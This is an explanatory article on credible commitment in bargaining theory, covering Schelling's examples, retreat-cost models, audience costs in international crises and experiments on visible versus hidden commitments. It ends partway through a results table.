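# Credible commitment in bargaining when the opponent cannot observe what binds you

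## What a bargaining commitment is and what it needs in order to work

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that a party takes in advance to remove some of its own later options or make them worse for itself. The party that binds itself is the committer, and the party whose behaviour it hopes to change is the opponent. The modern study of commitment begins with the American economist Thomas Schelling, who put the central idea as a paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): a bargainer may be able to limit what an adversary does only if he can first bind himself.

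Schelling was concerned with the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the seller would accept $15,000 or more, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. But if both know these limits, they also know that at any proposed price, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the sale. One of them eventually concedes because he expects the other not to. The price depends on those expectations, so a party that can change them can change the price.

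Schelling's buyer commits himself by making an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. The house is worth $20,000 to him, so at a price of $17,000 he would lose $2,000 (20,000 − 17,000 − 5,000) and would rather walk away. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. A seller who has seen the bet can choose between $16,000 and no sale, and takes the $16,000. The buyer profits by making himself worse off at every price above $16,000. His claim that he will not pay more is not a bluff, because the bet has made it true.

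### Three games and two kinds of equilibrium

Most of the theory uses three small games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum, say 12 euros, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the Nash demand game, which John Nash analysed in 1953, two players each name a share of the 12 euros at the same time. If the shares add up to 12 or less, each player gets the share he named. Otherwise, both get nothing. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. The table gives A's payoff first.

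| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only his own. The demand game has many, so the equilibrium concept does not determine how the money is divided, which Schelling also found to be open. Demands of six and six euros are an equilibrium, and so are demands of eleven and one, since the player who gets one euro would lose the deal by asking for more. Demands of twelve and twelve are also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only his own demand, although the result is impasse (a failure to agree where some agreement would have suited both).

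Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which driver swerves. In the third, a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each driver chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If B goes straight with probability p, then A earns (1 − p) − 10p on average by going straight and −p by swerving. These are equal at p = 1/10. Each driver then goes straight one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

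The ultimatum game exposes a weakness in Nash's concept. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything under 6 euros and the proposer offers 6. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it rests on a threat that the responder would regret carrying out, because if he were offered 1 euro, he would get 1 by accepting and nothing by rejecting. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that every threat and promise in a Nash equilibrium be worth carrying out if its moment came. We can find it by reasoning backwards from the last move. The responder will accept any positive offer and the proposer knows this, so the proposer keeps 11 euros, or all 12 if the responder also accepts zero. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced this refinement in 1965. Schelling's analysis of credible commitments inspired it, according to *Robert Aumann’s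 and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Schelling shared that year.

A commitment works by changing the game to which this backward reasoning applies. Suppose driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching and can still turn. A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone. B now gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 1. If A had only shouted that he would not swerve, B would have had no reason to believe him.

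A person choosing alone can never lose by having an extra option, since he can ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that this fails once there is an opponent, because visibly restricting one's own options may shift the opponent's choice in one's favour. The opponent has to see the restriction for this to work. Game theorists call two moves simultaneous whenever the second player has to choose without knowing the first move, even if an hour separates them. If A throws away his steering wheel in a game of chicken and B cannot see it, B faces the same payoff table as before.

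### A test with hidden and visible minimums

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of letting the opponent see a commitment. In it, 288 students in Jena bargained over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder fixed the lowest offer she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without seeing it. In another, the computer showed him this minimum before he made his offer, and the responder could not accept less afterwards.

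If both players are self-interested, the proposer should take all 12 euros when the responder's minimum is hidden, because a hidden minimum cannot influence the offer and a high one can only lose the responder a deal. When the proposer can see a minimum of 10, he can keep at most 2 euros, so the responder should get 10. In a third version, both players committed at the same time and then saw each other's figure, much as in the Nash demand game. The proposer should hold back from committing in this version, because he can do no better than wait and match whatever the responder has fixed.

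The students' demands moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. Visible minimums averaged 6.45 euros, and by the last round they were roughly 2.4 to 2.7 euros higher than hidden ones. Responders who could commit openly earned 1.24 euros more on average than those who could not. Hardly anyone pressed for 10 euros, though, and when both sides could commit, nearly all of them settled on 5 or 6. Agreement also became more common in the last round, by 21 percentage points when only the responder committed and by 26 when both did, although theory predicts no difference. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the restraint to reciprocity and a taste for equal opportunities. The experiment isolates the effect of observation fairly well, because every commitment was irrevocable and both players were told so. Outside a laboratory, bargainers have to make their commitments irrevocable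 themselves and convince the other side that they have done so.

### The conditions for a working commitment

A commitment works only if the person who makes it cannot easily get out of it. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Schelling pointed out that the seller can find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only moves the negotiation to another person, who may or may not be easier to reach. Betting with many people makes a release harder to arrange. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws the general rule that commitments that can be reversed with little loss will not elicit large concessions, so the loss from backing down needs to be measured against the demand.

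The opponent also has to learn of the commitment before making his own choice. A commitment he learns of in time is observable. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. Face to face, whoever speaks first wins. By post, an offer binds its writer when he signs it but reaches the other side days later, so two letters can cross, leaving both writers bound to incompatible offers and no sale. This can favour a party whom everyone knows to be out of reach, since no incoming letter can deter him from signing his own. But he must be out of reach before the other side commits. If he becomes unreachable only afterwards, missing the message leads to the loss of the sale.

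Knowing that a commitment exists is of little use to an opponent who cannot work out what it will do. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and the rest would get less. It had not settled the base figures, so no government could have told afterwards whether its allotment included a reward or a penalty, and Schelling judged the plan implausible for that reason. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, adds that threats do not work on someone who cannot hear them, understand them or control himself.

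An opponent can understand a commitment without believing it. Suppose only the members of one sect treat "cross my heart" as binding. A buyer whom the seller knows to be a member can end the haggling with those words, but a buyer who is not a member cannot. A member whom the seller takes for an outsider is worst off, because he has bound himself while the seller keeps waiting for a better price. A commitment is credible when the opponent believes that the committer will do what it requires. It is readable when the opponent can tell both what it will make the committer do and whether it really binds him.

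Finally, the opponent must still be free to yield. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which responsibility for an accident falls on whoever could still have prevented it. The committer tries to leave that chance with the other side. If the other driver has already thrown away his own steering wheel, neither can swerve. A commitment also fails when it demands more than the opponent can concede. If the buyer had bet on $14,000 against a seller who would not go below $15,000, he would have lost the house. People who expect threats exploit this condition by giving up the power to comply. A time lock on a bank vault protects the clerk because he cannot open the vault, provided that the robber knows this.

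### How observation can fail

Several of these conditions depend on what the opponent can see, and he can fail to see enough in different ways. The house sale illustrates these differences.

- The act is unseen. The buyer has made his bet and the seller never hears of it, or hears after signing an undertaking of his own. The secret doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* is the famous case.
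- The seller sees the act through noise or at a cost. A neighbour mentions a bet but may have misheard, or the seller would have to pay a lawyer to find out.
- The seller sees the demand while its force stays hidden. He knows that the buyer has bet on $16,000 but has no idea of the stake. With $5,000 at risk the buyer will walk away from $17,000. With $50 at risk he would go on gaining at any price below $19,950.
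- The seller knows the mechanism but cannot read it. The buyer has handed the purchase to an agent with sealed orders, say, and the seller can see the agent and the envelope without being able to tell what the orders are or whether the agent will follow them.

A better messenger might help if the opponent has heard nothing, but not if the opponent has seen the demand and can't tell how binding it is. In the first case, the opponent's sensible response is to carry on as before. In the second, the opponent has to guess, and may refuse the demand to find out.

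### Fixed demands, threats and promises

Discarding the steering wheel makes a fixed demand, because A will go straight whatever B does. A threat instead depends on what B does. Suppose A installs a device that steers straight if B goes straight and swerves if B swerves. B compares −10 with 0 and swerves, so both drivers get 0. A has avoided defeat but hasn't won anything. In other games, only a conditional commitment helps. A responder in the ultimatum game who committed to accepting every offer, or to rejecting every offer, would get nothing. Her visible minimum works because it commits her to rejecting only low offers.

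In the sense that interests Schelling, a threat is a statement that one will do something one would not want to do when the time came, such as ramming a car that fails to give way. A statement that one will fight if attacked may simply be a true report of one's incentives, in which case it needs no commitment to back it.

A promise binds the committer to do something the opponent wants. Corporations benefit from the legal right to be sued, for example, because nobody would lend to them without it. The opponent may have the power to release the committer from a promise, since it is made for his benefit, but he must not have that power over a threat or a fixed demand. Promises also have their own observation problem, which is whether anyone can check that the promiser performed. A voter in a secret ballot cannot sell his vote convincingly because he cannot prove how he voted, so a briber may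 have to pay based on the election result instead.

### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can aim to keep the opponent from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make him do something, for which Schelling coined the word compellence. To deter a driver from advancing, one can park across the road and leave him to decide whether to collide. To make a parked driver move, one has to drive at him so fast that one can no longer stop and only he can prevent the crash. A deterrer can set up the threat and then wait indefinitely. Compellence usually requires the committer to act first, and it needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can keep putting off compliance.

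Deterrence and compellence also differ in how easily an opponent can understand them. A trip-wire marks the line he must not cross, but a demand to "go back" leaves unclear how far he must go and whether a second demand will follow. Every threat needs a matching assurance, since a man who expects to be shot whether or not he stops has no reason to stop. In deterrence, the opponent can mostly see that the assurance holds, because he stays put and nobody shoots. In compellence, he has to trust the assurance unless the committer can design the pressure to end when he complies. President Truman did this in June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. He told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it had withdrawn from the Aosta Valley. The demand specified the area to leave, and the pressure would end when the troops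 left. The French depended entirely on those supplies and gave way.

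## How the cost of retreat makes a demand binding

A committer and an opponent are dividing a pie worth 1, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. The committer has publicly demanded a share, and if she accepts anything less, she loses a fixed amount c, her retreat cost. Both know the demand and the cost.

A bargainer incurs the retreat cost c only if she accepts less than she demanded. Accepting such an offer gives her the offer minus c, and refusing gives her 0, so she refuses any offer that is below both her demand and c. If her demand and c are both 0.6, for example, accepting 0.59 would leave her with −0.01. Her demand is therefore firm, and the opponent does best to give her 0.6 and keep 0.4.

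A demand of 0.8 with the same retreat cost of 0.6 is not firm. The opponent can offer 0.61, and she will accept because a gain of 0.01 is better than none. He then keeps 0.39 instead of the 0.2 he would have kept by meeting her demand. Her share is slightly larger than before, but the retreat cost leaves her with almost nothing. A retreat cost of 0.6 can make a demand of at most 0.6 binding, and a bargainer who asks for more loses most of what the commitment could have earned her. Schelling's house buyer stayed within this limit, since he held out for a gain of $4,000 with $5,000 at stake.

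The limit shifts if failure to agree is worth something other than zero to the committer. If she would get 0.1 from another buyer, she can hold out for 0.7. If failure would leave her with a loss of 0.4, she can hold out for only 0.2, because she would now lose from a breakdown as well as from a retreat.

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) used a version of the ultimatum game in which the responder announced the lowest offer she would accept and chose a penalty that she would pay if she then accepted less. The proposer saw both figures before making his offer. A high penalty cost the responder nothing unless she backed down, so a self-interested responder should have set it high enough to hold her to her demand. Fewer than 40% did, even though proposers were more likely to give in, and offered more, when the penalty was high enough. The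 experimenters tested whether the other responders were leaving room for a deal, in case the proposer had a high minimum of his own, by telling some responders what that minimum was. The results suggested that this was not the reason. Responders who disliked unequal outcomes were among those more likely to choose a weak penalty.

Under this rule, two commitments can also be incompatible. Suppose A has a retreat cost of 0.6, B has one of 0.5, and each makes the largest demand that cost can make binding. The demands add up to 1.1. A would end up with −0.1 if she accepted the 0.5 that B has left her, and so would B if he accepted the remaining 0.4, so neither backs down. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes this danger for two governments that have each roused public opinion over a disputed territory. If both would lose heavily by backing down, they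 risk a stalemate. If both could bear to back down, the one with less to lose is more likely to do so. In Muthoo's clearest case, an unelected government that would lose almost nothing by retreating faces a minority government in a strong democracy that would lose more, so the democratic government can expect the better deal.

### Costs that grow with the concession

The cost of a retreat is often not fixed but grows with the size of the retreat. A union leader who has promised her members $2 an hour can probably keep her job if she gets $1.95, but might lose it if she gets $1.60. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, the retreat cost therefore depends on how far the final share falls below the demand. The two sides state their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, the Nash bargaining solution determines the split by maximizing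 the product of the two sides' gains over no deal.

In the simplest case, each unit a bargainer concedes costs her a constant amount, k. If she demanded z and receives x, her payoff is x − k(z − x). This is zero when x equals kz/(1 + k), which is her break-even share. With k = 1 and a demand of 0.6, she breaks even at 0.3 and would prefer no deal to a smaller share. When the two sides' demands are incompatible, the Nash formula gives each side its break-even share and splits the remainder equally.

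A higher demand therefore raises a bargainer's share by raising the least she can afford to take. But the share rises by less than the demand does, and she pays for the shortfall. Her best demand is the highest one that the other side will still meet in full. When A and B both reason this way, their demands add up to exactly 1, and A receives

(1 + kA) / (2 + kA + kB).

If players A and B have equal marginal costs of retreat, they split the pie evenly. If A's marginal cost is 3 and B's is 1, A gets two thirds. Muthoo shows under fairly general assumptions that the equilibrium is unique and that a player's share rises with her own marginal cost of retreat. Neither player retreats in this equilibrium, so neither incurs the cost. It affects the division only because both know that a player who retreated would incur it.

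In the formula, each side's share depends on how its marginal cost of retreat compares with the other's. If A and B both raise theirs from 1 to 10, they still get half each, so neither gains from any money or reputation it gave up to do so.

### Public demands that leave both sides worse off

In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled negotiators who can make public demands before talks begin and who are penalised politically at home for accepting less. They found that a public demand gives a negotiator leverage. But when the two sides face similar penalties, they make incompatible demands and are both penalised for falling short, which can leave them worse off than if neither had made a public demand.

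A small example with Muthoo's division rule shows the problem. Each side has a marginal retreat cost of 0.5 and can either stay silent or publicly demand 0.6. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B stays silent | B demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A demands 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.45 |

If only one side makes the demand, it gets 0.6. If both do, they split the pie evenly, and each loses 0.05 for falling 0.1 short of its demand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by making the demand whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for secret negotiations, since negotiators cannot lock themselves into demands that the public does not hear.

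The example forces A and B to choose between silence and one figure. If they could name any figure, A would answer a demand of 0.6 with 0.48, which B would meet in full, and the waste would disappear, leaving Muthoo's efficient outcome. So whether public demands destroy value depends on what happens after they clash. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each delay is costly to them. Dutta (2012) notes in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* that the waste in this model disappears only in the limit as the cost of delay approaches zero. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, surveys commitments that are costly to make and may fail to hold, another source of waste that can be unavoidable.

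### Bargaining as competing attempts at commitment

Muthoo's model needs a separate formula to divide the pie after demands clash, and Leventoğlu and Tarar's needs a second round of bargaining. These additions make it hard to tell how much of the outcome comes from commitment. Dutta's model has neither. If the two demands add up to more than the pie, both sides choose at the same time whether to stick to their own demand or accept what the other has left them. Accepting costs a side k times the amount by which the demands exceed the pie. If both stick, both get nothing.

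Very unequal divisions cannot survive here, unlike in the Nash demand game, where any division can. Suppose both marginal costs are 1 and the players are about to agree on 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If B demands 0.5 instead, the demands exceed the pie by 0.4. B would end up with −0.3 by accepting 0.1 (0.1 − 0.4), so he will certainly stick. A would still get 0.1 by accepting the 0.5 left to her (0.5 − 0.4), which is better than nothing, so she backs down. B's demand is binding because A's large demand left him so little to retreat to.

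A more moderate division is safe from this manoeuvre. If the players are about to agree on 0.6 and 0.4 and B raises his demand to 0.5, he could still back down and keep 0.3. A can therefore expect him to, and if she does he has gained nothing by trying. In Dutta's one-round model, A's equilibrium share can lie anywhere between

kA / (1 + kA + kB) and (1 + kA) / (1 + kA + kB).

When both marginal costs are 1, this range runs from one third to two thirds. Raising A's to 3 moves the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so a bargainer with a higher marginal cost of retreat does better here too. Raising both to 9 narrows the range to between 0.47 and 0.53. As the costs grow without limit in a fixed ratio, the range shrinks to a single division.

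When retreat is infinitely costly, nobody can retreat, and the game becomes the Nash demand game, in which every efficient division is an equilibrium. But a bargainer who treats an irrevocable demand as the extreme case of a demand that is very costly to retreat from can rule out all but one of these divisions.

In the later model of Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players who reach an impasse can make new demands in the next round, but they value later agreement less. If the players know each other well enough to abandon any plan that leaves both worse off than they could be, they agree at once. As retreat costs grow, the possible divisions again narrow to a single one, which now also depends on the players' patience. If retreat is equally costly for both, but each round of delay reduces the pie's value by 5% for A and 10% for B, A gets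 two thirds.

Dutta shows that the Kalai bargaining solution selects this point. Kalai's rule gives the two sides gains in a fixed proportion, whereas Nash's maximises the product of their gains. The rules can give different results when the sides value the pie differently. Suppose A's satisfaction equals her share and B's equals the square root of his. Nash's rule gives A 0.67 of the pie. Kalai's rule with equal proportions gives her 0.62, which leaves both sides with a satisfaction of 0.62. In Dutta's model the proportion comes from the two sides' relative retreat costs and relative patience, not from fairness. Economists build one rule or the other into larger models, and Dutta's argument supports using Kalai's where negotiators bargain mainly by making retreat costly.

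Strangers may take longer to agree. Dutta finds equilibria in which they open with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. The delay is limited because the longer a player expects to wait, the less she loses by conceding now. Once the expected wait is long enough, her opponent can get a concession by asking for slightly less. If both players have a marginal retreat cost of 2 and each round reduces the pie's value by a tenth, these equilibria allow at most six rounds of delay.

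Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows how much of this moderation depends on retreat being possible. Pei's players pay a small fee to commit and then cannot back down. If neither commits, they divide the pie by an existing default. Nobody pays to commit to a share she would get by default, so each player knows that a committed opponent has demanded more than his default share. Whatever its size, any commitment worth making will therefore clash with a committed opponent's and succeed against an uncommitted opponent, so she may as well demand everything. Moderation returns only if each agreement becomes the default for the next negotiation. Then, when the players are patient and the fee is small, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every period.

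### Irrevocable demands in the laboratory

Commitments in Chlaß and Miettinen's Jena experiment were also irrevocable, yet responders asked for little more than half of the 12 euros when they could have held out for 10. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game asked for more, although their position mirrors that of a responder who can commit. In both cases one player names a division and the other can only take it or lose the deal. By the later rounds, about 80% of proposers claimed more than 6 euros, while about 80% of committing responders asked for 5 or 6. The difference grew with experience, so timidity or inexperience does not seem to explain the responders' modest demands. Responders who could commit did learn to profit from it, and by the last round they earned 2.3 to 2.4 euros more than responders with hidden minimums. But over the whole experiment, they earned about the same as proposers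 when only the responder could commit, and 0.35 euros less when both could.

Chlaß and Miettinen show that a simple model of reciprocity can account for the asymmetry. In the model, a player resents an opponent whose move has put an equal split out of reach, and each euro the opponent then receives feels like a loss of two thirds of a euro. If the responder commits to 7, accepting is worth 5 euros minus two thirds of 7 to the proposer, or about 0.33. Impasse gives him 2 euros and the responder nothing, so he prefers impasse. If she commits to 6, an equal split is still available, so he feels no resentment and accepts. The same degree of resentment makes a responder in the ordinary game accept an offer of 4, because the proposer would still get 2 euros if she rejected it, and she would resent that too. The model therefore predicts commitments of 6 and offers of 4, close to what the students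 did.

The researchers chose the figure of two thirds because it fits the data, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. They also consider a concern for equal freedom of choice, which predicts much the same behaviour. On either account, the retreat-cost rule is incomplete, because it gives how much a committer can insist on but assumes that the opponent will accept anything better than his material payoff from no deal. These opponents would reject some such offers, and the responders seem to have known that.

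When both players could commit, the proposers departed more clearly from the theory, committing when they should have waited. By the final round, their commitments were indistinguishable from the responders'. Both sides' demands were close to an equal split, so they rarely clashed. In a game with a known sum and a visible midpoint, people can bind themselves at the same time with little danger. Muthoo's governments fear a stalemate because they have no such obvious figure to agree on.

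People also have to learn the value of commitment. In another experiment, *The bargaining power of commitment* (2015), subjects who could send threats before a game resembling chicken did not exploit them in the first period but learned to with repetition. Those who often lied about what they would do lost bargaining power.

### Audience costs and the price of war

The main attempt to find retreat costs outside the laboratory concerns leaders who threaten other states. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition. At any point, either leader can attack, give way or keep escalating. The one who gives way pays audience costs, Fearon's term for punishment by a domestic public that has watched the confrontation. These costs grow as the confrontation goes on.

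The arithmetic is the same as in the retreat-cost rule, but the alternative to agreement is worse. Suppose a leader would lose 0.4 by going to war, and each week of public confrontation adds 0.1 to what she would lose by retreating. For the first three weeks she would rather give up everything than fight, but after the fourth week she would rather fight. If both leaders pass that point, neither will yield and they go to war, although both preferred a peaceful settlement at the start. If one leader passes it first, the other can see that he is the only one who can still back down.

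Fearon concluded that the side better able to generate audience costs is less likely to back down, and expected democracies to have this advantage. A leader who does not care much about the issue will drop out early, while these costs are still low, so an adversary can infer that a leader who stays is more likely to care about it. It is harder for him to judge a cost of retreat that he cannot see, but a known cost can change his behaviour because he can work out from it when she will no longer be able to give way.

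Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly threat that people tend to confuse. A leader ties her hands when she creates costs that she will bear only if she fails to follow through, as with a public ultimatum. She sinks costs when she spends money at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever she does next.

Under the retreat-cost rule, only tying hands makes a demand binding. If the leader spends 0.3 on mobilisation, her payoffs from fighting and from giving way both fall by 0.3, so the difference between them does not change, and neither does her choice. If the opponent already knew how much she valued the territory, he would learn nothing from the spending. It can help only if he was unsure, because a leader who cared little about the territory would have been less willing to spend that much.

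In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Real mobilisation does both, as Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. A state pays for its troops regardless of the outcome, which sinks costs, but the troops also make it more likely to win if war comes. Better odds make fighting more attractive relative to retreat, which ties the state's hands. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, so a government that sees an adversary's army assemble cannot assume that the adversary would fight rather than retreat.

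### What the public punishes

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises because leaders who expect them try to avoid incurring them. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem with experiments in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the American president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to intervene but had not done so. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so a difference in approval could be attributed to the broken threat.

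Tomz found that respondents thought less of a president who had made an empty threat. This penalty appeared under many different conditions and grew with the level of escalation, as Fearon's model assumes. Politically active citizens reacted especially strongly. Tomz also found some evidence that people disapproved because they cared about the international reputation of the country or its leader.

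These results establish that the public punishes a leader for backing down, but not that the punishment is large enough to bind her. A president may have to choose between retreat and war, and war can lose her more support. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made this objection and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. They could then show where domestic pressure matched a president's material incentives and where it conflicted with them. In the earlier example, an audience cost of 0.3 cannot hold a leader to a war in which she would lose 0.4.

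Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found another problem with Tomz's comparison between a president who stays out and one who threatens force and then retreats. The second president has broken her word, but she has also threatened to use force, which some citizens dislike in itself. Kertzer and Brutger designed an experiment to separate the two penalties and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

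Once a leader has made a threat, she incurs the penalty for belligerence whether she fights or retreats. In Fearon's terms, that penalty is a sunk cost, and only the penalty for inconsistency ties her hands. If an empty threat lowers a president's approval by eight points among a dovish public, and five of those points are for making the threat, then retreating loses her only three. The same speech can therefore bind a leader with hawkish supporters more tightly than one whose supporters never wanted the threat.

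If publics punish inconsistency, leaders should also be able to bind themselves to restraint. Levy and colleagues (2015) draw this implication in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* and test it with a survey experiment in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. This also matters for the assurances that accompany threats, because an opponent has more reason to comply when the leader would face punishment at home for breaking a public assurance.

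### Whether leaders use these costs

Survey respondents' disapproval of a hypothetical president who backs down does not establish that real leaders gain bargaining leverage from public threats. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any trace of it. They argue that leaders see unambiguous threats as imprudent and prefer to keep their options open, and that publics care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Publics may also punish a humiliating retreat when nobody made an explicit threat, in which case making one adds little to the cost of retreat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), examined a dozen crises between great powers and likewise found no evidence that the mechanism had mattered.

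Defenders of the theory have a good answer to part of this objection. If leaders expect to be punished for backing down, they will make few empty threats, so historians will find few punished retreats even if the theory is right. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff. But this doesn't explain why leaders would avoid clear threats that they fully intended to carry out, which should give them leverage. If they mostly choose ambiguity, they are giving up that leverage, perhaps because they value being able to back down more than a stronger bargaining position.

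Snyder and Borghard's other objection rests on their finding that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not understand audience costs in the way the theory requires. A foreign ruler may see a noisy parliament as a sign of division, or assume that a president can persuade the public to accept a retreat. The democratic leader is then like Schelling's sect member whom the seller takes for an outsider, because her retreat cost is real but does not affect the ruler's behaviour.

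The political scientist Jessica Weeks had already challenged the idea that autocracies do not generate audience costs. She argued that a leader can face these costs without voters if members of the elite have the incentive and the ability to act together against a leader who backs down, and if foreign governments can see this. Many autocracies meet these conditions, and in her statistical analysis of militarised disputes, democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. If Weeks is right, a ruler whose own colleagues can remove him has some experience of audience costs, so it is less plausible that he could not recognise them in others. But her argument also implies that democracies have a smaller advantage than Fearon supposed.

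Elections alone do not guarantee that the public will learn of a leader's retreat. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way of learning that its leader's foreign policy has failed. So for audience costs to make a demand credible, the public must be able to see the retreat, and the foreign government must know that the public would see it.

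*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimates each country's audience costs from how states behaved in disputes, rather than from surveys or case studies. A free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries all affect these costs, beyond the type of regime. Higher audience costs make a country more willing to start conflicts but discourage others from starting conflicts with it, and the estimates imply that larger costs everywhere would mean more peace overall. The estimates avoid the artificiality of a survey, but they depend on the assumption that leaders play the game in the model and know one another's costs, which Snyder and Borghard dispute.

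## When the opponent cannot see the commitment at all

Suppose driver A in a game of chicken throws away his steering wheel on a dark road, where driver B cannot see him do it. B learns nothing, so he makes the same choice he would have made anyway.

B's choice depends on q, the probability he assigns to A going straight. By the same calculation that gives the mixed-strategy equilibrium, B does better to swerve when q is above 1/10 and to go straight when it is below.

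If B assumes that any driver who still has a wheel will swerve, then q is the probability B assigns to A having thrown his away. If B sees A throw it away, q rises to 1 and B swerves. Otherwise q doesn't change, and if it was one in twenty, B goes straight. A then loses 10 instead of the 1 he would have lost by swerving.

A driver with a wheel can already go straight, so throwing it away in secret gives A no new strategy and gives B nothing to respond to. In the payoff table, it would only add a second copy of the row in which A goes straight. The game therefore has the same equilibria as when both drivers choose at the same moment, and A cannot gain in any of them by secretly throwing away his wheel. If both drivers expect A to go straight, B will swerve whether or not A has a wheel. If both expect B to go straight, throwing the wheel away turns A's loss of 1 into a loss of 10.

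A also gains nothing from a secret commitment in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. Suppose he discards his wheel unseen while B keeps choosing at random, going straight one time in ten. A then wins 1 nine times in ten and loses 10 one time in ten, which averages −0.1, the same as before. The risk of a crash rises from 1% to 10%, and B's expected payoff falls to −1.9.

A has also lost the ability to swerve, which he will want to do if he notices in time that B has no wheel either. Keeping the wheel weakly dominates discarding it in secret, meaning that it never leaves A worse off and sometimes leaves him better off.

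Hidden commitments can affect an opponent who knows they are common. If one driver in five races without a wheel and B knows this, q is at least 1/5 whoever he meets, so B always swerves. But a driver who has kept his wheel can also go straight and gain just as much from B's caution, so no individual has a reason to throw his wheel away.

### A commitment not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people treat visible and invisible commitments differently. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen to divide 100 points, worth about $3.60, in pairs in each of 15 rounds. Each person kept the role of A or B throughout but was paired at random each round. A made a demand, then B did. Payoffs followed the Nash demand game, so both got nothing if their demands totaled more than 100 points.

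B could commit himself by refusing to see A's demand before making his own. If A knows that B will see his demand, A can ask for 99 and expect B to take the remaining point rather than nothing. A demand that B cannot see can't pressure him to accept so little. The two players then choose as if simultaneously, and an equal split is the obvious outcome for them to coordinate on.

The experiment had four versions:

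- Visible choice (72 subjects). B decided whether to look, and A learned of this decision before making his demand.
- Hidden choice (44 subjects). B made the same decision at the same point, but A learned of it only after the round.
- Late choice (64 subjects). B decided whether to look only after A had made his demand.
- Benchmark (74 subjects). B always saw A's demand.

B should refuse to look at A's demand if A can see him refuse, but he should look if A cannot, because a hidden refusal cannot lead A to ask for less. If B asks for 50 without looking and A has asked for 60, B gets nothing, when he could have looked and taken 40. If A has asked for 40, B gets 50 when he could have had 60. Refusing is as good as looking only if A has asked for exactly 50 or for everything. There is a Nash equilibrium in which B does not look and both players ask for 50, but B is then using a weakly dominated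 strategy, as the driver does when he secretly discards his wheel.

The table gives the share of decisions of each kind and the average points that each player earned.

| | Share of B's decisions | B earned | A earned | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible choice, B refused to look | 70.7% | 46.3 | 46.1 | 92.4 |
| Visible choice, B looked | 29.3% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Hidden choice, B refused to look | 18.2% | 21.4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
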